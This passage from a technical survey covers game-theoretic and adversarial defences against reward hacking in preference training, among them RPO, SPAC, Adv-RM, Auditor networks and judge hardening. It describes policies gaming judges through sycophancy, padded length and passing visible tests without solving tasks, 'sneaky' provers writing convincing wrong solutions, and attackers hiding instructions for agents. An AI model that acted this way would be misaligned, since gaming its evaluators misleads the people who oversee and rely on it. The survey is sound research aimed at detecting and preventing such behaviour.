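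This objective is close to that of adversarial preference optimization, but it uses baseline answers instead of gold ones and a penalty for poor fit instead of a hard limit. The baseline can be any policy whose answers the data cover. Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the dataset.

Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, X and Y, and annotators have compared each with the same baseline answer. X won 60 of 100 comparisons and Y won 3 of 4. The best-fitting lead over the baseline is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which is 0.41 for X and 1.10 for Y. A policy that maximises the fitted score therefore picks Y.

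Now let the judge respond. Add up the loss over the comparisons instead of averaging it, set $\eta=2.5$ and leave out the KL penalty. If the policy picks an answer with $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons, the judge chooses that answer's lead $g$ to minimise

$$2.5\,g-w\log\sigma(g)-(n-w)\log\sigma(-g).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(g)=(w-2.5)/n$. In effect, the judge turns 2.5 of the answer's wins into losses. This has little effect on an answer with 60 wins, but it removes most of Y's wins.

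| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 60% | 75% |
| Fitted lead over the baseline | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Win rate under the pessimistic judge | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Lead under the pessimistic judge | 0.30 | −1.95 |
| Increase in the judge's fitting loss | 0.13 | 4.12 |
| Value to the policy, net of the minimum fitting loss | 0.88 | −0.74 |

The value in the last row is 2.5 times the pessimistic lead plus the increase in fitting loss. The pessimistic game picks X.

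This assumes the policy must always give the same answer. A language model can randomise, and here it does best by giving X 73% of the time and Y 27%, which raises the value to 1.14. The judge then turns only 1.8 of X's wins and 0.7 of Y's into losses, leaving both answers with a lead of 0.33.

The choice also depends on $\eta$. When $\eta$ is below about 1.3, a policy that has to pick one answer still picks Y. When $\eta$ is 3 or above, the judge can lower Y's score without limit, because Y has only three wins.

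X isn't clearly the better choice either. If every win rate for Y was equally likely beforehand, its expected win rate after three wins in four is 67%, which is still higher than X's. Pessimism makes more sense when the policy can search through many answers. An answer exactly as good as the baseline has a one-in-sixteen chance of winning all four comparisons. Among thousands of such answers, hundreds will win all four by luck, and a policy that maximises the fitted score will choose from those.

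### How the game becomes a single loss

Liu and colleagues reduce the objective to one loss on the policy. Without this reduction, optimising it would seem to take a lot of computation, since every policy has its own worst judge.

The first step is to swap the order of play, so that the judge moves first and the policy responds. The swap leaves the value unchanged if the set of judges is compact and the objective behaves like a convex function over it, as it does for linear reward models with bounded weights. Because of the KL penalty, the policy's best response to the judge chosen in the swapped game also solves the original problem.

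For a fixed judge, the policy now faces the usual RLHF objective, whose solution $\pi_r$ is the exponential formula. Let $Z_r(x)=\sum_y\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. The policy's maximum is then $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, averaged over prompts, which leaves a problem for the judge alone:

$$\min_r\;\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y_0\sim\pi_{base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal L_{BT}(r).$$

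Next, they reverse the exponential formula, as in SPIN:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

Substituting this for $r(x,y_0)$ cancels $\log Z_r$:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)=-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{ref}(y_0\mid x).$$

The final term doesn't depend on the judge, so it drops out of the minimisation. In the Bradley–Terry loss, $\log Z_r$ cancels as well, which leaves the DPO loss. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the language model being trained gives

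$$\mathcal L_{RPO}(\pi)=\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y_0\sim\pi_{base}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{DPO}(\pi).$$

Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's answers, which can be read as the effect of the judge's pessimism in the game. A pessimistic judge narrows the lead of other answers over the baseline's, so the policy that best responds to it still gives the baseline's answers fairly often.

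Liu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show why DPO alone may not be enough. The answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once $b$ has zero probability, no matter how the policy divides the rest between $a$ and $c$. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time therefore does as well on that loss as one that always gives the best. Adding the supervised loss on $a$ rules this out.

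The supervised term changes the direction of the gradient, because it pushes up the preferred answer's own probability. Changing $\beta$ in DPO wouldn't have the same effect, because for each pair it changes only how strongly the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### How good are the guarantee and the results?

Liu and colleagues compare the trained policy with any target policy whose answers the data cover. They measure coverage with a coefficient $C$. For each candidate judge, they divide its average error on the target's answers, relative to the baseline's, by its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If $C$ is finite and the true reward is one of the candidate judges, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the target's by at most order $C^2/\sqrt N$ with $N$ comparisons,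 ignoring factors that depend on the range of the rewards and the complexity of the set of judges.

This holds even if the data don't cover bad answers, because the pessimistic judge can lower a high score that is based on few comparisons.

The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be informative about most real training runs. If rewards range over 5 units, one factor is $(1+e^5)^2$, about 22,000. At 95% confidence, the bound then stays above 5, the largest possible shortfall, until there are more than 20 million comparisons, however good the coverage. By comparison, one of the datasets in the experiments has about 60,000 prompts. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data and how $\eta$ should change. With an averaged loss, $\eta$ should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so that the judge's discount shrinks at the same rate as sampling error.

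Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, choosing $\eta=0.005$ by its performance on held-out prompts. GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither differs clearly from 50%. On MT-Bench, RPO scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 for the first model and 7.92 to 7.69 for the second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with its own, RPO's length-adjusted win rates were 23.3% and 15.5%, compared with 21.2% and 15.4% for DPO.

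The gains are consistent but small. The difference was clearer during training, when DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred answers in its own dataset, while RPO kept that probability notably higher. The supervised loss directly raises that probability, so this result confirms that the loss works as intended but doesn't show that the policy exploits fewer of the judge's errors. Other researchers had already added similar supervised terms to preference training, and the game gives a reason to do so.

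### A critic that responds to each new policy

RPO removes the judge from the computation. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (SPAC), keep the two players and let them respond to each other over several rounds. The policy leads and the judge, which they call a critic, follows:

$$\max_\pi\;L(f_\pi,\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f_\pi\in\arg\min_f\;L(f,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{BT}(f).$$

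Here $L(f,\pi)$ is the policy's average lead over the reference policy's answers under critic $f$. The critic's problem is the same as in Liu and colleagues' game, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\eta$. But the leader's payoff leaves out the critic's fitting loss, which makes the game general-sum and changes the solution. With the data for X and Y and the same trade-off for the critic, a leader that solved this problem exactly would give X 85% of the time instead of 73%.

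Ji and colleagues' algorithm doesn't solve the leader's problem exactly. In round $t$, it finds the most pessimistic critic $f_t$ for the current policy, and then updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\exp\big(f_t(x,y)/\alpha\big),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a smaller step. This update, a form of mirror descent, treats the critic as fixed. In the toy example it stops changing the policy only when X and Y have the same score, which happens at 73%. The algorithm thus aims at the solution of the zero-sum game, even though Ji and colleagues write down a Stackelberg problem.

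Their guarantee doesn't depend on which equilibrium the algorithm finds, since it compares the trained policy directly with the optimal one. The proof links the two policies' true values through the critics' scores, all measured relative to the reference policy:

- The true reward function is itself a candidate critic, so the chosen critic can't do worse on the pessimistic objective. Apart from sampling error, its score for the current policy is therefore no higher than the policy's true value.
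- Over many rounds, mirror descent does nearly as well against the sequence of critics as any fixed policy, including the optimal one.
- The comparisons cover the optimal policy's answers, so a critic that fits them can't underrate those answers by much.

Together these steps show that, with $n$ comparisons and $T$ rounds, the average true value over all rounds falls short of the optimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from the $T$ rounds, so the last policy may not be good.

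The coverage assumption is called single-policy concentrability because the data have to cover only the optimal policy, not every policy that training might visit. It is still a demanding assumption for language data. The coverage coefficient is at most the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. If the best answer has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half, this ratio is about $10^{30}$ for a policy that always writes that answer. Ji and colleagues' coefficient can be much smaller because it measures the critics' errors, not the probabilities. Whether it is much smaller depends on how well critics that fit ordinary answers extrapolate to the best ones.

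To make the method practical, Ji and colleagues express each critic through the next policy, as SPIN does, so they train only one model. SPAC becomes DPO with a single round and a very large $\lambda$, and an imitation method like SPIN with $\lambda=0$.

The version Ji and colleagues tested departs further from the theory. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to grow with $\sqrt n$, which can make training numerically unstable. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and passed the policy's lead through a log-sigmoid, as SPIN does, a change the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

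They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, each on a different third of a 60,000-example preference dataset. The table gives the model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard and its scores on two of the six benchmarks in that average: TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
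| Starting model | 60.10 | 43.03 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 49.52 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.68 | 57.66 | 38.97 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.57 | 53.97 | 34.87 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 | 54.43 | 38.67 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 | 55.78 | 40.86 |

Nearly three-quarters of SPAC's final lead over DPO comes from these two benchmarks. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the starting model's score, while SPAC raised it slightly. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism helped the model retain existing knowledge by reducing overfitting.

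That's plausible, but SPAC also differs from DPO in training on the policy's own new answers over several rounds. SPIN does that too, and its decline suggests that more rounds alone don't explain the gains. But SPIN doesn't use the rejected answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pessimism from that of combining preference data with new answers. All the results come from one random seed. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't directly measure reward hacking.

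### Limiting doubt to the judge's last layer

Another way to keep the judge plausible is to limit how much its parameters can change. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (AdvPO; Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trained reward model. The model's last layer computes a score $\phi^\top e(x,y)$, where $e(x,y)$ is a vector of features of the prompt and answer. The adversary changes only the weights $\phi$.

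The adversary may move the weights further in directions that the comparisons say little about. If the answers in the data vary a great deal in length and hardly at all in humour, the weight on length can change only slightly and the weight on humour can change a lot. Let $M$ summarise the features in the training data, and let $g$ be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of a set of reference answers. The worst permitted judge then lowers the policy's lead over the reference answers by

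$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $b$ is the radius of the permitted region. A policy can avoid this penalty by resembling the reference answers, or by differing from them only in ways that the comparisons cover well. Since the penalty has a formula, training needs no separate search for the worst judge.

Earlier methods trained several reward models and penalised each answer according to how much the models' scores for it varied. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalising answers one by one. For example, putting more weight on length might lower one answer's score, while putting less weight on it might lower another's. Separate penalties would lower both scores, although no single judge could lower both. They justify the permitted region by assuming an infinitely wide network, so the region is an approximation for a real reward model.

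### When the worst case changes nothing

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to the preference data. In its framework, Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), the policy leads and a follower chooses a worst-case distribution of preferences. This is meant to protect training against wrong labels, including labels that a language model produces for itself.

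For each preference pair, the gap $\xi$ is the score that the policy implies for the preferred answer minus the score it implies for the rejected one. DPO maximises the average of $\log\sigma(\xi)$ over the observed distribution $\hat P$ of these gaps. SGPO's follower may replace $\hat P$ with any distribution $P$ within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, so it can move the gaps by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is of order $\varepsilon$ for distributions in this range.

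Their own Lemma 3.1 shows how little the follower adds if the gaps can take any value. The slope of $\log\sigma(\xi)$ is always between 0 and 1, so moving the gaps by $\varepsilon$ on average can't lower the payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. The follower can come as close to that limit as it likes by moving a few gaps very far. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for instance, it could take one pair in a thousand and lower its gap from 1 to −99, which would reduce the average payoff by 0.099. Hence

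$$\inf_P\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim P}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big]=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\hat P}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big]-\varepsilon.$$

The follower subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from every policy's payoff, so the same policy maximises both SGPO's objective and DPO's. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives the general result that if the steepest slope of the loss doesn't depend on the decision, the robust problem and the ordinary one have the same solutions, whatever the radius. The regret bound can still be correct, but in this setting DPO's solution satisfies it too.

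In Liu and colleagues' game, by contrast, lowering Y's score worsens the judge's fit to the comparisons far less than lowering X's, because fewer comparisons support Y's score. In SGPO, moving any pair's gap counts equally against the follower, however much other data support that preference. The follower therefore has no particular incentive to lower the scores of poorly covered answers.

Xu and colleagues also give theorems on the existence of an equilibrium and convergence to it. Existence requires a limit on the range of the gaps. Without one, there is no worst distribution, because the slope of $\log\sigma$ never reaches 1 and the follower can always do slightly better by moving fewer pairs further. With a limit, a worst distribution exists, but how much it raises the loss depends on the policy. The follower starts with the pairs that the policy already ranks most wrongly, where the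 loss is steepest. This changes how much each pair counts in training, so the solution can differ from DPO's. The equilibrium theorem and the simple formula in Lemma 3.1 therefore need different assumptions about the gaps.

The gains that Xu and colleagues report must then come from something other than the unrestricted worst case. A limited range of gaps, approximations in the training algorithm, and self-annotation could all contribute. In self-annotation, the policy starts from a small set of human comparisons and labels further pairs itself, which gives it much more training data and lets it train on its own recent answers. Testing whether the follower helps would require comparing runs with the same self-annotation procedure and different values of $\varepsilon$, including zero.

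### Errors that every judge shares

Pessimism about the judge protects against errors from having too few comparisons, and its effect shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If X had won 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons, a judge with the same $\eta=2.5$ on the summed loss would lower X's win rate by only 0.025 percentage points. This is what a developer would want if people preferred X for good reasons. But if X won because it was persuasive and wrong, the extra comparisons would make all the plausible judges converge on the wrong score.

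The theorems of Liu and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues do not cover systematic mistakes by the annotators. Both assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so any such mistake counts as part of the true reward.

This is a serious limitation for a judge of reflective approval that learns from quick comparisons. Adding a few careful verdicts doesn't automatically solve it. Suppose annotators who thought about X at length preferred it to the baseline in only 2 of 10 comparisons. Pooling these verdicts with the 60 wins in 100 quick comparisons would lower X's win rate only from 60% to 56%. The developer would have to give the careful verdicts much more weight, and the pessimistic objective doesn't determine how much.

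Judges can also share errors because of how they represent answers. In AdvPO, if a correct proof and a subtly flawed one have the same last-layer features, every permitted judge gives them the same score.

Measuring disagreement between judges has the same weakness. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a Stackelberg game between two language models. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and writes another. An ensemble of preference models predicts how likely an answer is to be preferred, and both players' payoffs depend on the variance of those predictions. The follower tries to raise the variance, and the leader tries to limit it. If every model in the ensemble gives a false but persuasive answer a 90% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, and the error doesn't affect either player's payoff.

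## What if a second policy is trained to fool the judge?

A pessimistic judge marks down answers that the comparisons barely cover, even when they are good. A developer can instead search for bad answers that the judge overrates and train the judge on them. Usually, a second policy, called the attacker, earns reward for writing bad answers that the judge scores highly. The judge then retrains on those answers, and the main policy trains against the updated judge.

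In adversarial preference optimization, the main policy also does the attacker's job, though not very efficiently. It earns reward for any high score, and many high-scoring answers are good. A separate attacker gains nothing from those, so its training goes entirely into finding the judge's mistakes, and the developer can discard it afterwards. Its problem is

$$\max_{\pi_{adv}}\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{adv}}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y\text{ is a bad answer to }x.$$

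The hard part is enforcing the constraint that the second policy's answers are bad. The judge under attack scores these answers highly, so something else has to establish that they are bad.

### Mathematics with an answer key

An early experiment at OpenAI avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a larger language model, the prover, write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, estimate whether each was correct. The prover received one of two roles at random. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, for wrong ones that did. The same model was therefore both the attacker and the main policy. In the formal version of the game, a solution that fits the role always earns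 more than one that doesn't, so a sneaky prover can't gain by writing a convincing correct solution.

In each round, the verifier first trained on a balanced mixture of solutions by provers from earlier rounds, labeled using the answer key. The prover then trained against the new verifier with reinforcement learning.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also judged them more accurately. This was the main aim, because a prover rewarded only for correctness had reached higher accuracy but wrote solutions that people found hard to check.

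The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them. This does no harm when the labels come from an answer key, because they stay correct. If people had supplied the labels, those labels would have become steadily less reliable as the sneaky prover improved.

### A second judge in place of the answer key

Most requests to a language model have no answer key. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a developer could search for answers on which the reward model and human annotators disagree, but this requires annotators throughout the search. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Adv-RM that replaces the annotators with a second reward model.

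Let $r_1$ be the judge under attack and $r_2$ the second judge, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{adv}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ \text{a lower value} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

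Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, which makes the second judge's score count for much more than the first's. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 0.5 with the first judge and −3 with the second gets a reward of 30.5, whereas one that scores 3 and 1 gets −7. So although the researchers describe the method as a search for disagreement, the attacker is in effect trained to find the answers that the second judge scores lowest among those the first still rates above average. When the researchers gave the two judges equal weight, the attacker's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

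They keep the attacker's answers that pass the threshold and have a disagreement score at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's answers. Each becomes the losing answer in a comparison. The winning answer comes from the starting policy, and $r_1$ rates it above that policy's average but below the attacker's answer. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the judge from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, and they stop.

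The attacker was very effective against judges that had not had this training. In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the scores treated as correct. An answer counted as a strict success if the judge rated it above average and the gold model rated it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy, trained for three times its optimal training time, succeeded on 1.3%. The ordinary policy's answers often remained good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

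Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and checked whether the attacker's answers were worse than ordinary ones. The table shows how often each evaluator judged them worse.

| Judge under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

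The exploits were crude, such as repetition and nonsense text. Each judge had its own weaknesses, and attacks on one rarely worked on another.

Hardening the judge mainly made later policy training more stable. In the synthetic setting, it raised the best gold reward only slightly, but the policy kept most of that reward, while other policies lost theirs to reward hacking. With real preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary judge. A much simpler method, which adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts, also performed well but was less stable. The hardened judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed (84.0% against 83.3%). The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

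### When disagreement is a poor sign of badness

Adv-RM infers that an answer is bad from the second judge's low score and the size of the disagreement, without asking a person. Bukharin and colleagues tested this inference by comparing disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among the starting policy's, where disagreement was almost no guide to quality. They conclude that large disagreements indicate bad answers and small ones are mostly noise. This is a reason to use disagreement to find attacks rather than to penalize every answer during policy training, as some earlier methods do.

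A large disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong, but it may be the second one. The attacker's reward rises when $r_2$ falls, whether the answer is bad or $r_2$ underrates it. If $r_2$ underrates a good answer, Adv-RM would train the first judge to rank that answer below an ordinary one. For the largest judge, human annotators did not find the attacker's answer worse in about a fifth of the pairs, which makes those pairs doubtful as training data.

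An attacker can also learn to exploit whatever judges its success. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes this in a related setting, where an attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards and an automatic evaluator decides whether it has succeeded. The evaluator counted false successes, so the attacker's reward kept rising while its prompts increasingly lost the original request.

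Like an ensemble of preference models, this method misses errors that both judges share. If both score a bad answer at 2, the attacker earns −18 with $\lambda=10$, so training steers it away from the answers the developer needs to find. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which was inherent in their synthetic experiments because the two judges learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

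The 24% in the table may reflect errors shared by the judge under attack and the evaluator. Both were Llama models, and the evaluator missed most of the faults that people saw. But the figure could be low for other reasons, since an attack counted only if the evaluator preferred the ordinary answer regardless of which answer came first.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead label an answer according to which policy produced it. They train a policy on the human comparisons with every preference reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each token, they choose a continuation that the judge scores highly from those to which this policy assigns high probability. They also use a well-trained policy and choose continuations with low scores, to find good answers that the judge underrates. Adv-RM doesn't look for underrated answers. Pathmanathan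 and Huang's method needs no second judge, but it still inherits the annotators' mistakes. If annotators preferred a persuasive falsehood, the policy trained on reversed preferences will tend to avoid writing it.

### Looking for exploits inside the judge

A judge's final score may hide information that the judge has already computed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a small network, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the features that feed the reward model's last layer. The Auditor outputs the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a policy that maximises

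$$r_\theta(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty. It gains by scoring highly without looking like an exploit.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but many of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so Beigi and colleagues compare each Hacker answer with the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Let $G$ be the amount by which the reward model scores the Hacker's answer above the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, with $G=0$ if the Hacker's answer scores lower than the preferred one. Let $C$ be the cosine between two directions in the reward model's feature space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. The researchers treat an answer with a high value of $(1-C)\,G$ as an exploit, because it outscores the answer that people preferred but differs from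 the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer does.

The Hacker and the Auditor train in alternation, with safeguards similar to those other adversarial methods need. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading it. It also trains on a store of past exploits, and the Hacker trains against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor. The main policy then trains with the reward $r_\theta A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that an answer is genuine and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring answers, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these averages gives 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit loses nearly all its reward. The formula requires $r_\theta$ to be positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small probability would raise it.

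The experiments covered three models and three kinds of reward hacking: abandoning correct answers when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing too much, and passing visible tests without solving the programming task (code gaming). The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of programming tasks where the policy's first attempt passed the held-out tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Tasks solved |
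|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original judge | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Original judge with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several judges | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
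| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two judges share. This explanation fits the argument about disagreement, but they didn't measure how often the two judges agreed on an exploit.

The comparison with the retrained judge is more informative, because both judges used answers from the same Hacker. The Auditor still did much better, especially on code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the Auditor acting continuously during policy training, whereas retraining is a one-time repair. But they freeze the Auditor before the main policy starts to train, so the policy faces a fixed scoring rule in both cases. The advantage more likely comes from how the Auditor learned. It had many rounds against a Hacker that adapted to it, and the researchers checked its examples of good answers against measures of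 true performance.

This method also misses errors in the human comparisons. A persuasive falsehood that resembles what annotators preferred has a $C$ close to 1, so the method doesn't count it as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues list such failures among the method's limitations.

### Attacks that carry their own labels

A developer can avoid the labelling problem by making bad answers from existing ones. An answer with a few words scrambled, for example, shouldn't score higher than the original. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this idea to reward models, retrievers (which find passages relevant to a query) and rerankers (which put those passages in order). They edit the text with automatic procedures rather than a trained attacking policy, and add a loss that penalises the judge whenever an edited version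 outscores the original.

They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against different edits and tested each model on 100 prompts with four attacks. In the first three, a search program edits a rejected answer up to 512 times and succeeds if the edited answer scores higher than the preferred one. The first attack changes characters and words at random, the second uses the reward model's gradients to choose replacement words, and the third uses a language model to suggest plausible ones. In the fourth, the program inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises.

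| Judge trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack helped most against that attack and often did little against others. Combined training, which also included small perturbations of the judge's internal word representations, made the judge the most robust overall. Fluent swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be the judge's mistakes, since that many edits can change an answer's meaning.

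Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened judges of the same size. The policies trained with hardened judges stayed closer to the starting model. With a medium-strength hardened judge and the weaker of two KL penalties, a language model rated the hardened judge's policy better in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary judge's policy better in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but modest. Better accuracy on ordinary comparisons probably doesn't fully explain them, because a more strongly hardened judge was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one but trained policies as good as the medium-strength judge's.

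### What a failed attack shows

Adv-RM stops when its attacker fails. This is a sensible way to decide when more rounds are no longer worth their cost, but it doesn't show that the judge has reached an equilibrium. Let $V(\psi,\theta)$ be the payoff of an attacker with parameters $\psi$ against a judge with parameters $\theta$, and let $\Psi_B$ be the attackers that a given training method can reach with budget $B$. Then

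$$\max_{\psi\in\Psi_B}V(\psi,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\psi}V(\psi,\theta).$$

A failed attack is evidence that the left side is small only if training found the best attacker within reach. An equilibrium requires that no attacker at all could improve its payoff, which is a condition on the right side. It also requires that the judge could not improve by changing its own parameters, which an attack doesn't test.

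Testing with too small a search can make a model look much more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever that they had trained heavily against random edits. A search with 8 candidate texts, 8 variants of each and up to 128 steps fooled it 9% of the time, down from 72% before the training. When they doubled the candidates and variants and allowed 512 steps, about 16 times as much search, they fooled the trained retriever 78% of the time.

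The attacker's objective matters as well as its budget. *CoDeL* (2026) studies attackers that hide instructions in material that a language-model agent reads. Against a frozen defender, an attacker rewarded only for success levelled off at about 51% success. An attacker with an additional term in its reward reached 66%, so the first attacker's plateau understated how vulnerable the defender was.

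A low success rate may also mean only that the defender has learned to resist a particular set of attacks. The *CoDeL* attacker's success rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds when it used a fixed set, but took ten rounds to fall from 29% to 3% when it kept learning. *SafeReview* (2026), which trains language models to resist hidden instructions when reviewing scientific papers, retrains its attacker against each new reviewer for this reason.

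Adv-RM retrains its attacker too, but its attacks lack variety. Adding more than about 1,000 of them made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on similar examples. Two rounds may therefore be enough to remove the faults this attacker tends to find, while leaving others. Errors that both judges share would also remain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside checks can settle on shared shortcuts.

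Rare successes matter more in policy training than in a test, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common. If an attack fails on all 128 test prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Even at 1%, a policy that writes 50,000 answers during training would fool the judge about 500 times.

The main policy may also train for longer than the attacker did. In Adv-RM, training an attacker takes about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, the same as an ordinary policy run. If a developer relies on the hardened judge to train a policy for three times as many steps, that policy has more opportunity to find the judge's errors than any single attacker had, though it is rewarded less directly for finding them. Developers could get stronger evidence that the judge is robust by training new attackers with more compute, different objectives and a different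 second judge, and by having people check a sample of the answers that all the judges rate highly.

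## Should the judge or the policy move first?

Suppose a policy can exploit a judge in two ways, A and B, and the judge can check for only one of them. An exploit scores 0 if the judge checks for it and 1 if not, while an honest answer always scores 0.6. The game is zero-sum, so the judge's objective is to minimize the policy's score.

| | Judge watches for A | Judge watches for B |
|---|---|---|
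| Policy uses exploit A | 0 | 1 |
| Policy uses exploit B | 1 | 0 |
| Policy is honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the judge first commits to watching for A, the policy uses B and scores 1. If the policy commits first, the judge can watch for whichever exploit the policy chose, so the policy's best option is to be honest, which scores 0.6.

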